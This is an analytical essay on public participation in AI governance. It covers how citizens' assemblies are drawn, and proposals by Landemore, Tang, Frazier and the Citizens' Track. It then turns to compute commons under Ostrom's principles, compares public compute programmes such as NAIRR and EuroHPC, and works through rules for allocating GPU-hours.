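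Some tasks also suit a panel better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility, but should not be asked to diagnose a technical failure. Diagnosis takes specialised knowledge, and the details the panel would need could be dangerous if they leaked. Emergencies are harder to assign, because the response involves value judgements but often has to be fast. An assembly could not have met in the 90 minutes the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June, but it could have decided months earlier what kind of danger justifies taking a model offline, leaving officials to judge whether that danger had arisen.

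### How a panel is drawn and run

Organisers usually begin by writing to thousands of randomly chosen households. Typically only a few per cent volunteer, and they tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than their neighbours. To correct for this, organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and fill them through a second lottery among the volunteers.

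In *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found that one widely used program for the second lottery gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, because their combination of characteristics was hard to fit into the quotas. Their method raises the lowest individual chance as far as the quotas allow.

Members then read briefings and question experts and advocates from opposing sides. They talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the most confident members from taking over, and return to the full panel to draft recommendations and vote. Organisers normally pay members and cover their travel, because people with little money would otherwise drop out.

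Quotas matter because a small random sample can easily miss a small group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, the chance that a panel of 100 people drawn entirely at random includes none of its members is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Bringing that chance down to 5 per cent would take a panel of about 300. Germany has roughly 1 per cent of the world's population, so more than a third of global panels of 100 people drawn this way would include no Germans.

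Organisers can use a quota to guarantee a seat for a German, but only if they decide in advance that nationality matters. A panel of 100 cannot reserve a seat for every group that a model's release might affect, such as patients with a rare disease whose treatment depends on research using open-weight models. Even if one of these patients had a seat, nobody could expect that person to speak for all the others.

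The same arithmetic limits what a close vote can show. If the public were evenly divided on a proposal, a random panel of 100 would still give it at least 55 votes almost one time in five, but at least 67 votes less than one time in a thousand. A panel that claims to speak for a population therefore needs a large majority behind its main recommendations. Even then, the vote indicates what people would think after hearing the same evidence, which may differ from what they think now.

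Drawing a global panel is harder because no worldwide register of addresses exists. The Global Assembly met in 2021, ahead of the COP26 climate conference. Its organisers first drew 100 locations by lot, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen, and asked local groups to recruit candidates nearby. A second lottery then picked one person for each location while balancing the panel by age, sex, education and views on climate change.

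The way a panel is drawn does not determine how much power its members have. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) condenses Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation into a four-tier model, based on nine case studies. The tiers range from the present arrangement, in which experts and companies design systems for others to use, to an aspiration that communities will govern AI as shared infrastructure. Even a perfectly drawn panel can rank low on this scale if its sponsor is free to ignore it.

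### Landemore and Tang's assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a slower pace. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, then argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that agreement among laboratory heads would not be enough, because the race between American laboratories is linked to the race between the United States and China. The laboratories and American officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race between laboratories.

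Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a "stag hunt" than to the prisoner's dilemma many people compare them to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but nobody would do so unless they doubted the others. For Landemore and Tang, the stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a country or company can gain by racing alone.

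Some invented payoffs show what this argument depends on. They are the value to one side of each combination of choices:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

If one side believes that its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds. Both sides can slow down without a world government forcing them to, but each needs good reason to trust the other. If the 3 were a 5, so that a lead was worth more than a shared slowdown, racing would be worth more at any level of trust, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

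Landemore and Tang say that trust requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host could provide some of the verification. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to believe the evaluators. Landemore and Tang would therefore turn to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

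The reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown only partly support the stag-hunt reading. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, while his adviser David Sacks told the labs they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's support for continued limits on chip sales to China. Amodei wrote that labs in democratic countries could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed.

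Amodei's condition fits a stag hunt because it rests on fear of what the other side would do. Trump's response fits less well, because a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated may value the lead more than the slowdown, and a credible witness would not change that. An assembly might sway him by making racing unpopular at home, but it would do so through political pressure rather than the trust between rivals that a stag hunt depends on.

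An independent assembly could not order anyone to slow down. The laboratories would have to act on its conclusions, and the US and Chinese governments would have to support them or at least not block them.

Landemore's essay of the previous month outlines a possible global process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months, with regional differences shown separately. People from around the world would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore considers the United Nations the natural convener of this last stage.

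Landemore had earlier proposed a slower process built around in-person assemblies, with Sorota and Tang, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). The chatbot stage saves time but gives up random selection, because users of ChatGPT or Gemini are not a random sample of humanity, however many of them reply. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected the exclusion. In the United States, that correction took until 1920 for voting rights, which makes it a poor precedent for a process designed to be quick.

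The resulting text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court enforces it. She suggests that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for compute or chips. But only governments and chip suppliers could impose those penalties, and the most important of those governments is competing in the AI race.

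### Frazier's council and federal contracts

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a narrower plan. AI companies already write "constitutions", documents that set out the values their models should follow. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three of these constitutions, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

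Council members would serve for two years, after three months of briefing on AI. They would choose among submitted constitutions rather than draft their own. Frontier laboratories, a few research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures could submit one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the submissions and test models trained on the winning constitutions. If new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, the Center could recall the Council and suggest amendments. Otherwise the choice would stand for two years, after which the next Council could keep, amend or replace it.

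Frazier chooses a lottery partly because too few people took part when Facebook let all its users vote on some of its policies. In the last such vote, in 2012, turnout was below 1 per cent, and the result would have bound the company only if turnout had reached 30 per cent. A council needs only 100 people to take part. Frazier also thinks Congress is too unpopular for the public to accept its choice of values for AI.

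The federal government would have to write the Council's decision into its purchasing rules, either under a new law or through the executive's existing control of procurement. Companies could ignore the Council and give up federal contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects private buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard. On the Democracy Levels scale, a purchasing rule that automatically adopted the Council's choice would put the Council at L3, well above the advisory panels in most other proposals.

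The Council would influence how a model behaves once the government buys it, but would not decide whether it is released. A company could still publish a dangerous model's weights without consulting anyone. Because the Council would approve three constitutions, each company could also pick the one it found least demanding.

The Center would have considerable influence over a body meant to give the public a voice. It would help compile the training material, along with experts from government and industry, and decide when to recall the members mid-term. It also belongs to the department that cut off access to Fable 5. A separate secretariat, with critics of the industry among the trainers, would reduce this problem. The length of service would be another problem, since a carer or a self-employed plumber may not be able to give up so much of two years, even with pay.

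### Connected by Data's options and the Citizens' Track

Connected by Data, a British campaign group for public influence over data and AI, has approached the question from the side of international institutions. In 2024 its paper *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* set out five options. Each would depend on a different body to act on the result:

| Option | How it would work | Who would have to act |
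|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Citizens examine the conclusions of AI summits and scientific reports | Summit hosts and the reports' authors |
| Independent global assembly | One panel from around the world considers AI as a whole | Governments and companies, with no prior duty to do so |
| Distributed dialogues | Local organisers hold many discussions on shared questions | National and local authorities, and any global body that collects the results |
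| Online collective intelligence | Large numbers of people submit and rate ideas through software | The government or company that commissioned the exercise |
| AI as a topic in other deliberations | An assembly on, say, health also considers AI | Whoever convened that assembly |

The first option could most directly inform an existing decision, because governments already follow the summit or report. The independent assembly could choose its questions more freely, but it would have no ready audience for its answers.

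The Citizens' Track, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, combines several of these ideas. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), came out on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). The paper proposes "docking points", places in international meetings where officials would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberation. Funders would pay for community assemblies and for the staff who connect them to those meetings, and practitioners would supply the assemblies with reliable briefing material.

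In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data asked that the UN's scientific panel look at gaps in the evidence on public attitudes, and that the findings of earlier public dialogues be visible throughout the event. It also asked the Dialogue to identify questions needing wider deliberation and to invite assemblies around the world to discuss them. The Dialogue's co-chairs, and the member states behind them, would have to agree to this. The organisers of the 2027 AI summit, also in Geneva, are the campaign's other main target.

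More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The recurring themes included "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means seats for organisations rather than panels drawn by lot. By the end of July the Citizens' Track on AI had published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it was designing materials for community assemblies.

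A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which supports the campaign, could eventually supply the panel. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes it as still being built, with climate as its first subject. But the UN Dialogue controls neither chips nor models. Even if its chairs accepted every request, citizens would be heard in a forum that can only try to persuade the governments and companies that control them.

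### What companies have tried so far

AI companies began experimenting with public panels in 2022. In a conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked Tang how far a wider group of people could settle decisions on AI policy, and where such systems fail. The main experiments since then have used very different methods, and few were full citizens' assemblies.

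| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | A representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, plus a roundtable | Which AI risks matter most and need evaluation |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to gather public views on how AI should behave |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot |
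| Meta's first Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Meta's later Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Generative AI, including transparency and data retention |
| Anthropic's AI interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for |

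No published evidence shows that any of these exercises changed whether, when, to whom or in what form a company released a model. This is partly because they dealt with risks, behaviour and platform rules rather than a particular release.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, began its exercise with OpenAI with a "wiki survey", in which people compare pairs of statements and can add their own. In a second conversation on the site of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang summed up by saying that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust one model for everyone behind closed doors, and that people wanted good governance and a company more accountable to its users. They were asking for a say in decisions, which they could not get from a ranked list of risks.

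Democratic Inputs paid each team $100,000 to build and test a prototype. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge model responses. It then changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, where their views differed from it, but OpenAI chose which changes to accept.

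The best evidence of an effect on a model comes from Anthropic's exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project. They used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add new ones. Polis groups people who vote alike, so that organisers can find statements with support across the groups. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics and did about as well at language and mathematics.

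Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. The result supports her claim about bias on that test, but one comparison of two small models is a weak basis for generalising. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a handful of outside experts.

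Meta's forums came closest to a citizens' assembly. Meta ran the first one with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, and participants discussed proposals in small online groups. Anthropic's 2025 interviews reached over twelve times as many people as Meta's largest forum, in one week and in 70 languages, but each person talked only to an AI interviewer. Interviewing more people gives a more precise picture of Claude's users, but it doesn't let those users deliberate with each other or give them any influence.

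Governments and universities have also run panels. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who replied discussed fraudulent online advertising, much of it made with AI. They met in small video groups on Stanford's online platform, which The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* credits with helping to balance participation. That summer Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for platforms. Unlike the companies that ran similar exercises, the ministry could prepare legislation.

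Canada's Gen(Z)AI assembly brought together 100 people aged 17 to 23 in Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Halifax over seven months. *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, presents the assembly's proposals on AI and online harms, which would take effect only if the Canadian government adopted them. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh announced recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments, including an assembly on AI, in *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026).

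### Do members learn enough, and who controls the agenda?

The companies have published little data on how much participants in their experiments learned, so the best evidence comes from deliberation on other topics. James Fishkin's "deliberative polls" are especially useful because a random sample of people answers the same questions before and after discussion.

In the first deliberative poll, in 1994, about 300 British people spent a weekend discussing crime policy. They answered more factual questions correctly at the end than at the beginning. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. In America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 US voters, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for a costly plan to give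 every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

These results weaken the claim that ordinary people can't learn a complicated subject or will only repeat their party's line, but they do not show that panel members could judge an AI laboratory's test results. Prison policy is easier to explain in a weekend than a dispute over whether a jailbreak is serious, and the most important evidence about an AI model may be classified or known only to its developer. A panel could more plausibly set the limit that the results must meet.

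A change of opinion also doesn't show that members were well informed, because slanted briefings would change opinions too. A sponsor can do the most damage here, since it chooses the question, often selects the experts, and decides what happens to the answer. Meta asked its first forum about harassment in virtual reality rather than, say, whether to publish the weights of its next model. Members can ask for other witnesses, but they rarely have the time or standing to demand a different question.

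Polls in Texas show how outside control can limit a sponsor's influence. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies paid for deliberative polls of their own customers. Committees that included consumer and environmental groups checked the briefing material, and state regulators attended to answer questions. Averaged over the eight polls, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The companies then added wind power to their plans. State rules required them to consult customers, and they would have found it hard to hide the results from regulators who had attended.

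An AI company that ran the consultation on its own model would gain further control, because the model would summarise what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. A summary by such a model could unintentionally skew the world's answers towards one culture. Landemore proposes having several companies' models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but she admits that a few laboratories would still control all the models.

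Sponsors can also discard a panel's proposals. President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of the 150-member Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but he then rejected three, and his government weakened many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Ireland handled its assembly on abortion differently. In 2017, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. The parliament put the constitutional ban to a referendum the next year, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove it. The assembly's vote was not binding, but the referendum provided a way to act on it and gave the electorate the final say.

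The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should look instead at lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly disbands after a few months, whereas a union, a party or a patients' movement can return to a company year after year. Frazier's successive councils would partly meet this concern, although their members would still leave after two years while the companies' lobbyists stayed.

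### Whom the public wants in charge

Recent polls show that Americans are worried about AI. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Wiblin reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Neither says when the polling was done or gives the exact questions. The 63 per cent figure is particularly hard to interpret because it combines AI development with data-centre construction, which many people oppose for local reasons. None of these figures shows whom the public would trust to decide.

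Surveys by the Pew Research Center, by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, and by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute come closer to that question:

| Survey and field dates | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US adults, 12–18 August 2024 | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% had little or none |
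| Pew, same survey | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or none |
| Gallup, US adults, 25 April–5 May 2025 | Who should test the safety of AI systems? | 72% chose independent experts, well ahead of government or the developers |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing, UK adults, October–November 2024 | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a serious risk of harm? | 88% said it was important |

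Respondents in these surveys tended to want testing by someone other than the developer, and those in Britain also tended to want a public authority able to stop a dangerous product. The American answers suggest little confidence in either the government or the companies. These views are compatible with support for a citizens' panel, but the questions did not offer one as a choice. The surveys also predate the US government's interventions of June 2026.

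Between 10 November and 23 December 2020, Pew surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about citizens' assemblies in general. In each country, about three-quarters or more said it was very or somewhat important for the national government to create assemblies that debate issues and make recommendations about laws. The question described advisory panels, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a panel that could block a model release.

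Supporters also hope that participation will raise trust in government. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* cites Taiwan, where Tang found that public trust had risen after the government introduced new digital tools and changed how it communicated. Other things changed in the same period, including the governing party, and the government's early response to the pandemic was widely praised, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from participation.

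## Shared compute governed by its users

Advocates of a compute commons think people need a share in the compute itself. They see citizens' panels, consultations and outside reviews as limited because these leave the compute with its present owners, who can ignore inconvenient advice. Academics can't test a developer's safety claims without chips, and speakers of a neglected language can't get a model for it just by persuading a committee.

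Users of shared compute also need a say in its rules, because whoever donates compute can withdraw it. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers researchers time on publicly funded machines and on services that companies contribute. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in January 2026. A researcher who had planned a project around one of these offers had no vote on the pause.

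A user-run cluster would give its members less influence over model releases than supporters sometimes suggest. Members could train, test and release their own models, but they would still have no say in releases by OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Ostrom's eight principles on one cluster

Many shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems lasted for centuries because a defined group of users made and enforced its own rules. Ostrom used this evidence in 1990 to answer the biologist Garrett Hardin, who had argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. In Hardin's account, each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so everyone adds animals until the grass is gone. People usually concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent this. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described land open to anyone.

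She found eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share and the failed ones tended to break. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them for AI. They suit compute because an hour on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, is unavailable to everyone else while one person uses it. Suppose twelve universities, two hospitals and a group of start-ups share a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, which can supply nearly 8.8 million GPU-hours a year. The principles might work like this:

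1. Clear boundaries. The members list the machines they share and the people who may use them, so a start-up can't lend its login to a large customer.
2. Rules that fit local conditions and match use to contribution. A hospital that pays a tenth of the costs gets roughly a tenth of the hours, and patient data stays on a separate part of the machine.
3. Collective choice. Most of the people whom a rule affects can help change it. If long training runs keep blocking everyone else, the members can vote to cap them at 48 hours.
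4. Monitoring. The people who check usage are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Graduated sanctions. A group that reserves 100 GPUs and leaves them idle first gets a warning, then a month at the back of the queue, and only then a suspension.
6. Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes. When two laboratories need the same week before a conference deadline, three members from other institutions decide within two days.
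7. Recognition of the right to organise. The ministry that helped pay for the cluster accepts the members' rules and does not overrule them at will.
8. Nested levels. Each university divides its own hours, the members together govern the cluster, and a federation of clusters arranges exchanges between them.

Monitoring is much easier here than in a fishery because the scheduling software already records every job. Other principles are harder to meet. Chips become outdated within a few years and don't grow back like grass, so the members must find the money to replace them. Farmers who dig an irrigation canal contribute their own labour, whereas taxpayers usually pay for a public supercomputer. A ministry will therefore find the seventh principle difficult to accept, because it must answer for money that the users did not provide.

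### A taxonomy of AI commons

Garrido-Merchán extends the idea beyond compute to five layers of resources: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Copying a dataset or a model's weights doesn't use them up, but somebody still has to clean the data, keep records of consent and replace benchmarks that have leaked into training sets. Too little of that work gets done if everyone leaves it to others.

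The five layers and eight principles form a grid of 40 cells, and an institution usually fills several. For example, a group of hospitals that trains a shared model without pooling patient records covers the data and compute layers. Garrido-Merchán rates such a group as strong on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice but weak on graduated sanctions. A public compute programme covers the compute layer, where it is strong on monitoring and recognition but weak on collective choice.

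This weakness matters because Garrido-Merchán regards collective choice as the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a company or a regulator. He still counts NAIRR and Europe's public supercomputers as compute commons, but neither qualifies yet if a commons is something whose users must help make and enforce the rules.

The taxonomy also shows why controlling one layer may achieve little. A community may hold a model's weights openly and still depend on a cloud company to run it. Garrido-Merchán therefore argues that the durable AI commons are those that pool several layers. But the grid only describes what an institution does, so it can't establish that institutions with more filled cells last longer or serve their users better. Ostrom could compare arrangements that had survived for centuries with others that had collapsed, but most AI commons are only a few years old.

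### Five public programmes

Public compute programmes in the United States, Europe, Britain, India and California differ greatly in size and in who owns the machines, but much less in who makes the rules.

| Programme | Capacity | Who may apply | Who scores applications | Who governs | Can users or the public change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | About 1,360 H100-class chips on five federally funded systems, plus older chips and company services (January 2026) | Researchers and teachers at US-based organisations, mainly universities and non-profits | At least two peer reviewers, then a committee that includes every resource provider | The National Science Foundation, with other agencies | No vote; an elected user forum will give feedback |
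| EuroHPC AI Factories | 19 factories (April 2026); the largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 chips | Companies, researchers and public bodies in the EU and associated countries | Technical checks for small requests, expert evaluation for large ones | The European Commission and participating states | No vote; a volunteer user group gives feedback |
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips, and the smaller Dawn (2025) | UK-based researchers and smaller companies | The public research funder UKRI, with expert reviewers for larger requests | The science ministry and UKRI | No vote |
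| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips that private providers rent out (early 2026) | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | The mission's officials and the experts they appoint | The electronics and IT ministry | No vote |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Undecided | Undecided | A consortium would design it; its operator is undecided | Undecided |

#### The United States

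NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent (Government Executive, 2026). In September, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded two supercomputing centres, in San Diego and Texas, $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by then.

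An applicant writes up to three pages, and reviewers judge the project's fit with national focus areas, its feasibility and its need for the machines. The matching committee then chooses a machine and may change the number of computing hours. Companies that contribute resources sit on this committee. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to stay hidden from these companies, and a researcher who plans to expose flaws in a company's model has reason to ask.

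NAIRR's users will have their own forum, but it will have little power. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) requires the operations centre to set up the forum, and users will elect its chair and board. Users can share good practice and give feedback there. An NSF office oversees the whole programme, and even the operations centre receives no funding to run the competitions that select NAIRR's resources. The forum would reach L1 at most on the Democracy Levels scale, because NSF does not have to follow its advice.

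#### Europe

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries. An AI Factory combines one or more of these machines with technical support. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 12 supercomputers and 19 AI Factories in April.

Small companies can get modest amounts of free computing time quickly. On the "Playground" track, EuroHPC JU checks eligibility and technical fit within two working days and serves applicants in order of arrival. Companies that want more than 50,000 GPU-hours apply through a separate track with a fuller evaluation. Scientists usually wait longer. EU Space (2026) lists review times of one month for AI and data-intensive projects and six months for the largest requests.

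The 39 participating states and the Commission each appoint one member of EuroHPC's board. The EuroHPC JU document *Governing Board* places the user group outside the governance structure. Independent experts on a separate committee help rank proposals, and in November 2026 both of the committee's seats for the social sciences and humanities were vacant. These experts often use supercomputers in their own research, but they do not represent other users.

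The EU also wants much larger "AI gigafactories", which private consortia would run with public support. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires the Commission and at least 55 per cent of the participating member states, representing 65 per cent of those states' population, to agree on the main decisions about them. The board must correct any serious imbalance between types of user in the EU's share of the computing time, but a university or start-up that thinks it has been crowded out has no formal way to make the board investigate.

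#### Britain and India

Britain's programme is built around large national machines, and the government plans to expand it twentyfold by 2030. India pays part of the price when approved users rent chips from private providers. Its users therefore have some choice of supplier, which researchers assigned to a national machine may lack. That choice does not let India's users change the size of the subsidy or decide who qualifies for it.

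#### California

CalCompute could give a wider range of people a say in setting the rules. California Legislature's *Bill Text* for SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, calls for a consortium to design a public cloud for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The law reserves some of the consortium's 14 seats for labour organisations and for public-interest groups such as consumer advocates. None of the other four programmes guarantees such groups seats on its main board.

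The consortium can begin only when the legislature funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported in May 2026 that the legislature had not yet done so. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed that deadline but no filed report.

The consortium would also dissolve once it submitted the report. Its labour and consumer members would help write the first rules, but they would keep a role afterwards only if the report recommended one and the legislature agreed.

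#### Access rules that decide how models are released

The rules on who gets compute can also determine how a model is released. NAIRR requires researchers to make their results openly available. The EU regulation allows free computing time for projects that develop open frontier models, if the models are widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe.

Such conditions give something back to the taxpayers who paid for the machine. They also partly settle whether a model's weights should be released before anyone has trained it. If a publicly funded biology model turned out to be dangerous, a rule in favour of openness would push its developers to release it irreversibly. A governing body with public members could decide in advance when to make an exception. At present, officials write these conditions and users accept them when applying for compute.

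### Dividing 100,000 GPU-hours among six applicants

When applicants ask for more hours than a programme has, somebody has to decide how to share them. EuroHPC JU (2024) scored AI projects from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria. Projects that scored at least 3 on each and 10 in total got time in order of application until it ran out. This was simple, but it favoured organisations with staff who could write a proposal quickly. NAIRR is more flexible. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it moves a good project that is too large for its chosen machine to another one, as far as capacity allows.

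Suppose six applicants request 140,000 GPU-hours from a pool of 100,000, and all of them pass the quality threshold. The start-up, the college and the charity count as small organisations. The table shows what each applicant would receive under four different rules:

| Applicant | Score out of 15 | Hours requested | Ranking by score | Proportional cut | Lottery (average) | 30% reserved for small organisations |
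|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 14 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 35,700 | 37,900 | 50,000 |
| Established AI company | 13 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 28,600 | 27,900 | 20,000 |
| Teaching hospital | 12.5 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 14,300 | 13,600 | 0 |
| Start-up | 12 | 15,000 | 0 | 10,700 | 10,300 | 15,000 |
| Small college | 11.5 | 10,000 | 0 | 7,100 | 6,900 | 10,000 |
| Patients' charity | 11 | 5,000 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |

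Ranking gives the hours to the projects reviewers score highest. Here the university laboratory and the company get everything they asked for, the hospital gets half, and the three small organisations get nothing. This is a good result if the scores are accurate, but only half a point separates the hospital from the start-up, and a different pair of reviewers could easily have reversed them. Reviewers also tend to reward experience with large machines, which applicants can't gain without access to one.

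With a proportional cut, every applicant gets 71 per cent of its request, but a training run that needs 50,000 hours may be worth little if it stops after 35,700. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the university laboratory asked for 70,000 hours instead of 50,000, total requests would rise to 160,000 and each applicant would get 62.5 per cent. The laboratory would receive 43,750 hours, about 8,000 more than before, and the five applicants that had asked honestly would get less.

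In the lottery, organisers draw the applicants in random order and meet each request in full until one no longer fits. That applicant gets whatever hours remain, and those after it get none. On average, the results come close to the proportional cut, but any single draw is very different. The charity has a 68 per cent chance of getting all 5,000 hours and a 32 per cent chance of getting none. A lottery therefore suits projects that need their full request to be useful. It relies on reviewers to reject weak proposals, which is easier than ranking good ones exactly. It will sometimes pass over the best proposal, and a laboratory with salaries to pay may struggle with the uncertainty.

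Under the last rule, the programme reserves 30,000 hours for small organisations and allocates the rest by score. The start-up, college and charity then get everything they requested. The company loses half its hours and the hospital loses all of them, although the hospital scored higher than any of the three. A reserved share therefore shifts the shortfall to organisations just outside the definition of "small". A large company might also set up a subsidiary to qualify.

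EuroHPC already reserves computing time by type of user. Adra (2025) reports that the industrial track can use up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's own share of the machines and gives small AI companies free access.

No technical test can settle which rule is fairest. A user vote can't either, because the result depends on how the votes are counted. Suppose the six applicants choose between ranking and the reserved share, and each votes for whichever gives it more hours. With one vote each, the reserved share wins three to two, with the university laboratory abstaining because it gets 50,000 hours under both rules. If votes are weighted by hours requested, ranking wins 60,000 to 30,000.

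The EU has faced a similar choice. When the board makes decisions about the public body that oversees each gigafactory, participating states will vote in proportion to the money they have committed to it. States that pay more have more to lose, but weighting votes by money on a user board would give the largest institutions control of a machine meant to help the others.

### Are public pools too small to matter?

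Private frontier clusters are much larger than most shared ones. The pool of 100,000 GPU-hours in the example would keep the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster described at the start busy for only five hours. Even if NAIRR could combine all its H100-class chips into one machine for a single project, a training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly six years. A programme that divides those chips among hundreds of teams can't train a model that rivals the leading private ones.

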